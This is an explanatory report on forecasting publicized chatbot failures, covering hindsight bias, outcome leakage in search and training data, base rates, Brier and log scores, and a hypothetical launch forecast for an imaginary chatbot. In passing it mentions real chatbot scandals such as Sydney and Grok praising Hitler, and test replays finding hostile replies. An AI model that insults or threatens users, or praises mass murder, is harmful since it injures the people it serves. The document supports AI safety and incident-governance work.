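In all 24 comparisons, students gave an outcome a higher probability if they believed it had happened, and the average increase was 10.8 percentage points. In the second experiment, students learned an ending but had to answer as if they hadn't, and the increase was still 9.2 points. In the third, they had to guess what uninformed students would say, and the increase was 8.7 points. Neither figure differed significantly from 10.8, so trying to ignore the ending did little to reduce the effect.

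Knowing the outcome also changed which facts seemed important. Students rated the fact that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses" at 5.78 out of 7 if they thought the British had won, and 4.11 if they thought the Gurkhas had. Anyone who knows what Sydney did will probably find Deepa Gupta's forum complaint more significant than it would have seemed in November 2022.

The effect may be less reliable than these results suggest. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an online record of replications, lists three attempts to repeat the study. One, with 890 participants, found the bias, but the other two did not. Guarding against it is still sensible because doing so takes little effort.

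Since people can't reliably ignore what they know, a hindcast has to keep later information away from the forecaster. To hindcast Grok's praise of Hitler, a researcher could give the forecaster only the public prompt, the news archive and the list of past incidents as they stood at noon on July 7, 2025. The researcher should select documents by a general rule, because someone who knows the outcome would be tempted to favor the revealing ones over the dull ones.

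Testing a forecasting method on a past scandal requires forecasters who don't know the outcome. Such people are hard to find if the scandal is famous, and AI forecasters can learn the outcome by accident when they search the web. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, searched Google for 393 questions with known answers and limited the results to pages from before each question opened. For 71 percent of the questions, at least one page contained major information from after that date, and for 41 percent, at least one page gave the answer outright. One article from 2016 had a sidebar about a missile launch in December 2023. On 93 questions with such leaks, a model's Brier score improved from 0.24 with pages without leaks to about 0.11 with the most revealing pages. Always answering 50 percent would have scored 0.25, so nearly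 all of the model's apparent skill came from the leaks.

Researchers can keep search results from revealing the outcome of a forecasting question by saving them while the question is still open. *ForecastGym* (Tao, Li and Fan, 2026) saved results from four search services every two days for 150 questions. Repeating the same searches after the events, even with date filters, returned results that effectively revealed the outcome for up to 92 percent of the questions.

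The model may also have learned the outcome in training. Zhang and Stadie (2026) show in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* that even a weak leak of this kind can make a forecast look much more accurate than it should. If a leak moves a forecast a fraction *w* of the way to the truth, it removes a fraction *w*(2 − *w*) of the Brier score, where lower is better. For example, if an event happened and the forecast would have been 40 percent without the leak, a leak that moves it halfway to the truth raises it to 70 percent and cuts its score by three quarters, from 0.36 to 0.09.

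A common check for such leaks compares a model's scores on events before and after its training data ends. But Zhang and Stadie found that four of five leading models failed this type of check on questions whose answers they couldn't have memorized. Models legitimately know more about events close to the end of their training, which looks the same as a leak on this check. For Grok's July episode, the safest choice would be a model released before July 7, 2025, even though newer models would probably reason better.

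### Launches after which nothing happened

A researcher who starts from the news will find mostly events that happened. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel et al., 2025) criticizes a collection of test questions that other researchers wrote from news articles. One question was whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Nobody would have asked that unless it had already happened, and even simple classifiers could guess more than 80 percent of the answers in that collection.

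The same problem arises when researchers look for warning signs of chatbot scandals. Suppose a maker edited the system prompt in the week before eight of ten scandals. If it also edited the prompt in eight of ten quiet weeks, the edits would not be a useful warning sign.

A forecaster needs to record every chatbot launch and every known change on the day it happens, before anyone knows the result. Release notes, app stores and published prompts are better sources than news stories. Withdrawn products have to stay in the record, because those that fail worst are among the most likely to be withdrawn.

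Hindcasts also need questions that could have been settled either way by now. In December 2026, a researcher who collects settled questions of the form "Will this chatbot threaten a user before 2030?" will find only yes answers, because nobody can confirm a no until 2030.

### A question that strangers can settle

Forecasters and judges have to agree in advance on what counts as a publicized failure. The wording below is for a forecast about Lantern, an imaginary chatbot that an imaginary company, Halden, plans to launch in January 2027.

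| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Product | Lantern, in any version that Halden offers to the public |
| Period | The 30 days after launch. The question is void if Halden has not launched Lantern by March 31, 2027 |
| Kind of misbehavior | A reply that insults or threatens the user, praises mass murder, sexualizes a real person or encourages self-harm |
| Access | A member of the public or a journalist got the reply through an ordinary account |
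| Outlets | By the last day, at least two of Reuters, the Associated Press, the BBC, The New York Times and The Guardian have reported it in articles of their own |
| Disputes | Three judges, named in advance and unaware of the forecasts, decide by majority within two weeks. If they cannot establish that the reply was real, the answer is no |

Requiring "articles of their own" keeps one wire story from counting twice when another outlet reprints it. The deadline applies to the articles as well as the replies. Judges would still have to decide cases the wording doesn't settle, such as whether a comic "roast" is an insult if a user asks Lantern for it and then complains about the result. The forecaster must use the same definition when counting past failures, or the base rate will describe a different event.

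Even experienced question writers make mistakes. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) report in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* that Metaculus, a forecasting website, has had to annul about 8 percent of its questions. They had AI agents draft 14,073 questions and had other agents check whether each was clear and possible to settle. After these checks and the removal of duplicates, 1,499 remained. An expert examined 100 of these and annulled three, two because the source named in the question did not publish the necessary data and one because a government shutdown had interrupted its collection. Settling a question by hand took 13 minutes on average, so 200 launches would take about a week's work if the cases were no harder.

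### Beating the base rate

In 1884 Lieutenant John Finley of the US Army issued 2,803 tornado forecasts, of which 100 predicted a tornado. He put their accuracy at 95.6 to 98.6 percent. But the National Weather Service's *The Start of Tornado Forecasts* points out that he would have been right 98.2 percent of the time if he had always predicted no tornado. A forecaster could achieve similarly high accuracy by predicting every week that no chatbot will cause a scandal.

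The Brier score avoids this by scoring probabilities:

*B* = (1/*N*) × Σ (*p*ᵢ − *o*ᵢ)²

Here *p*ᵢ is the forecast for launch *i*, *o*ᵢ is the outcome (1 for a failure, 0 otherwise), and *N* is the number of launches. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) added up the errors for both "rain" and "no rain", so his scores are twice as large. He showed that a forecaster who can't tell one occasion from another gets the best score by always stating the long-run frequency. If that frequency is *f*, the score is *f*(1 − *f*), which MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, calls "the score to beat".

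Suppose that 15 percent of launches fail. A forecaster who always predicts 15 percent scores 0.15 × 0.85 = 0.1275. A skilled forecaster can tell which half of the launches have a 25 percent risk and which half have a 5 percent risk.

| Launches | Skilled forecast | Expected score of skilled forecast | Expected score of always saying 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky half | 25% | 0.1875 | 0.1975 |
| Safer half | 5% | 0.0475 | 0.0575 |
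| All | | 0.1175 | 0.1275 |

The skilled forecaster can identify launches that are five times as risky as the others, which would be very useful to a maker, but improves the score by only 0.01. On any one launch, the difference between the two scores varies a lot by chance, with a standard deviation of about 0.069. The standard error, which measures how far an average is likely to stray by chance, is 0.069/√*N* after *N* launches. For the gap of 0.01 to equal two standard errors,

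*N* = (2 × 0.069 / 0.01)² ≈ 190

Even with 190 launches, the measured gap would be less than two standard errors about half the time. Raising the chance of reaching two standard errors to 80 percent would take about 380 launches. With only 20 launches, split evenly between the two groups, the skilled forecaster would do worse than the base rate 16 percent of the time and tie with it 22 percent of the time.

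Changing the failure rate changes the number of launches needed much more than the number of failures:

| Average failure rate | Rates in the two groups | Launches needed | Expected failures among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 2.5% and 0.5% | About 2,350 | 35 |
| 15% | 25% and 5% | About 190 | 28 |
| 30% | 50% and 10% | About 70 | 20 |

The main list has averaged 2.25 major episodes a year since 2023. At that pace, collecting 28 failures would take more than 12 years, and by then the products and their faults would have changed. Forecasters therefore can't validate a method within a useful time using major episodes alone.

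Counting milder incidents would reduce the number of launches needed. If one article in a technology magazine were enough to count as an incident, the failure rate might double to 30 percent, and about 70 launches would be enough. However, a forecaster might be good at predicting silly mistakes and poor at predicting scandals that force a company to withdraw a product. The register should include both kinds, with a separate forecasting score for each, even if the score for major scandals remains uncertain for years.

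Predicting measured misbehavior rates helps more, because a chatbot's maker can check a predicted rate against hundreds of thousands of replies after a single release. OpenAI did this with GPT-5.4, and froze its predictions before looking at the results. But one flaw in the simulation can distort the predictions for many categories of misbehavior at once, so 20 categories don't amount to 20 independent tests. Forecasters who predict a rate correctly also can't tell from it which reply will reach a newspaper.

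For very rare failures, the Brier score hardly distinguishes a bad forecast from a terrible one. On both the Brier score and the log score, closer to zero is better. If a failure happens, a forecast of 1 percent gets a Brier score of 0.98 and a forecast of 0.01 percent gets 0.9998. The log score, which is the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened, separates them clearly, at −4.6 and −9.2. A forecaster who said the failure was impossible would score minus infinity.

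A prize for the best score can also distort the forecasts. MacKay notes that forecasters who are behind near the end of a tournament may exaggerate their forecasts in the hope of a lucky win. He recommends collecting all forecasts in advance and avoiding winner-takes-all prizes.

### Forecasts that defeat themselves

Suppose a forecaster gives each of ten launches a 60 percent chance of failure and sends the makers the reasons. Five makers fix the faults and have no trouble. Three of the other five launches fail, which matches the forecast. The forecaster's Brier score is 0.24 over the five unchanged launches but 0.30 over all ten, which is worse than the 0.25 for always saying 50 percent. The overall score is worse because it includes the launches where the warnings did the most good.

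One remedy is to make the forecast conditional, such as "40 percent if Halden keeps this instruction, and 12 percent if it removes it". The judges then score only the forecast whose condition was met. This scoring is still not quite fair, because makers choose what to fix. If they fix the faults they know to be real and ignore the doubtful ones, the unchanged launches will be safer than the forecasts imply.

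Sealing some forecasts would remove that bias. A forecaster could send a random half to the makers and keep the rest secret until the period ends. The forecaster could also publish a cryptographic hash of each sealed forecast, a short code computed from its text, to prove later that nobody had altered it. But it would be wrong to seal a forecast that a chatbot will encourage children to harm themselves. In such a case the forecaster should warn the maker, and testers could later run the version the maker abandoned on a set of prompts agreed on beforehand. This would show whether the fault existed, though not whether it would have made the news.

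A public forecast can also make a failure more likely. In 1887 General William Hazen ended the Army's tornado forecasts because of a belief that they would do more harm than the tornadoes. Those forecasts could not cause a tornado, but users who read that Lantern may insult people will try to make it do so. Forecasters should therefore publish the probability at once but tell only the maker which prompts cause the failure, until the maker has had time to fix it.

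### What outsiders lack

| Missing information | What it would help estimate | Best public substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Replies per day, by country and type of request | Exposure | Occasional announcements of user numbers |
| Every change to the model, prompt, filters and tools | How often changes lead to failures | Release notes, published prompts and monitoring of paid access |
| Results of all tests, including failed ones | The misbehavior rate before launch | System cards and replays of public conversations |
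| Complaints, and faults that the maker caught in time | How many failures were narrowly avoided | Almost none |

Even a maker's own records are incomplete. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* cites a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3 percent of the incidents. The paper also lists information an investigator would need that conversation logs leave out, such as who approved a change, what risks they accepted and whom they could alert.

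Makers have a reason to withhold such records, because a log that could improve a forecast could also help somebody sue them. In *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, a talk at a US government workshop, McGregor (2026) observes that accident data are politically difficult because they bear on both safety and product liability. A trusted third party could hold the full records and publish only counts, such as the number of prompt changes each month and how many the maker reversed.

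### Forecasting in other safety fields

Forecasting incidents is established practice in epidemiology, aviation, cybersecurity and shipping, but *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* finds that it has barely begun for AI. The paper also notes that mature high-risk fields routinely collect reports of near misses, and that AI has no widely used system for doing so. These reports would be especially valuable for chatbots because major failures are so few. A forecaster learns almost as much from an antisemitic reply that a filter blocks just before Grok posts it as from one that causes a scandal.

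Cybersecurity has the closest equivalent to a yearly forecast of AI incidents. The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), a nonprofit, predicts how many software flaws will enter a public catalog each year. In February 2026 it gave a median of 59,427 for the year, with a 90 percent range from 30,012 to 117,673, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FIRST Forecasts Record-Breaking 50,000+ CVEs in 2026* (2026). By mid-year the count was well above expectations. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) reports an updated figure of roughly 66,000, which is about 11 percent above the February median and well inside the range.

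According to DIGIT, FIRST's forecast for 2024 was more than 6,000 too low, but the 2025 total fell within its forecast range. Anyone can check this record because FIRST publishes numbers and ranges for a defined count. Forecasters of chatbot failures could do the same now. The 2026 figures also show the risk of relying on past trends, since APNIC attributes the rise to AI-assisted discovery of flaws and structural changes in reporting.

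Weather forecasters also learned to separate two kinds of alert. A tornado outbreak on Palm Sunday 1965 killed about 266 people in the Midwest. The forecasts had been fairly good, but the Weather Bureau concluded that the public did not understand them. It introduced the term "tornado watch" for conditions in which tornadoes are possible. A "warning" means that somebody has seen severe weather or expects it soon. Forecasters of chatbot misbehavior could issue a watch for the first month after a launch. They would issue a warning if testers saw hostile replies, or if a line like the one about politically incorrect claims appeared in the prompt.

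### A trial run

Halden plans to launch Lantern on January 18, 2027, and gives a forecaster access a month earlier. The forecaster starts with the question above and an imaginary register of 200 comparable launches, judged by the same rules.

| Launches in the register | Total | Failed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 200 | 30 | 15% |
| Nobody outside the product team could stop the launch | 86 | 18 | 21% |
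| Tests found more than one hostile reply in 5,000 | 49 | 15 | 31% |
| Both | 30 | 10 | 33% |

The base rate is 15 percent. Halden admits that only Lantern's own team can delay the launch, which raises the estimate to 21 percent. Testers then replay 10,000 ordinary conversations and find four hostile replies, so Lantern belongs in the last row.

If the forecaster treated weak control and poor test results as independent evidence, and multiplied their effects on the odds, the estimate would be about 40 percent. That counts some of the evidence twice, because makers with weak controls also tend to have worse test results. The last row avoids this by counting launches with both problems, but it contains only 30. The forecaster therefore uses the formula for combining a small group with a larger one, giving the 21 percent rate the weight of ten launches:

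*p* = (10 + 10 × 0.21) / (30 + 10) ≈ 30%

The forecaster can check the 30 percent chance of a story against Halden's traffic estimate. Four hostile replies in 10,000 give an estimated rate of about 0.045 percent, so about 2,250 of the 5 million replies Halden expects in the first month would be hostile. Each would need about a one in 6,300 chance of causing a story for the overall chance to be 30 percent. Lantern's chats are private, and at the one in a million used earlier for private replies, the overall chance would be only 0.2 percent. The forecaster keeps the 30 percent because the register counts real stories, whereas the one in a million came from conversations about suicide, which people are much less likely to post online than an insult from a chatbot.

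Three days before launch, Halden adds an instruction telling Lantern to stand firm when users are wrong. The testers repeat the replay and now find 20 hostile replies. The register has no similar case, so the forecaster has to use judgment. She issues two conditional forecasts, 45 percent if the instruction stays and 30 percent if Halden removes it. Halden removes it, so the judges later score only the 30 percent forecast.

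If no story appears within 30 days, the forecast scores 0.09, worse than the base rate's 0.0225. If one does appear, the forecast scores 0.49, better than the base rate's 0.7225. Either result alone would be weak evidence about whether the method works. But if the forecaster also records the earlier estimates of 15 and 21 percent, and does the same for the next few hundred launches, the scores will show how much, if at all, each kind of evidence improves the forecasts. If forecasts that include release practice do no better than the base rate, forecasters can stop collecting that information and spend the time on tests.
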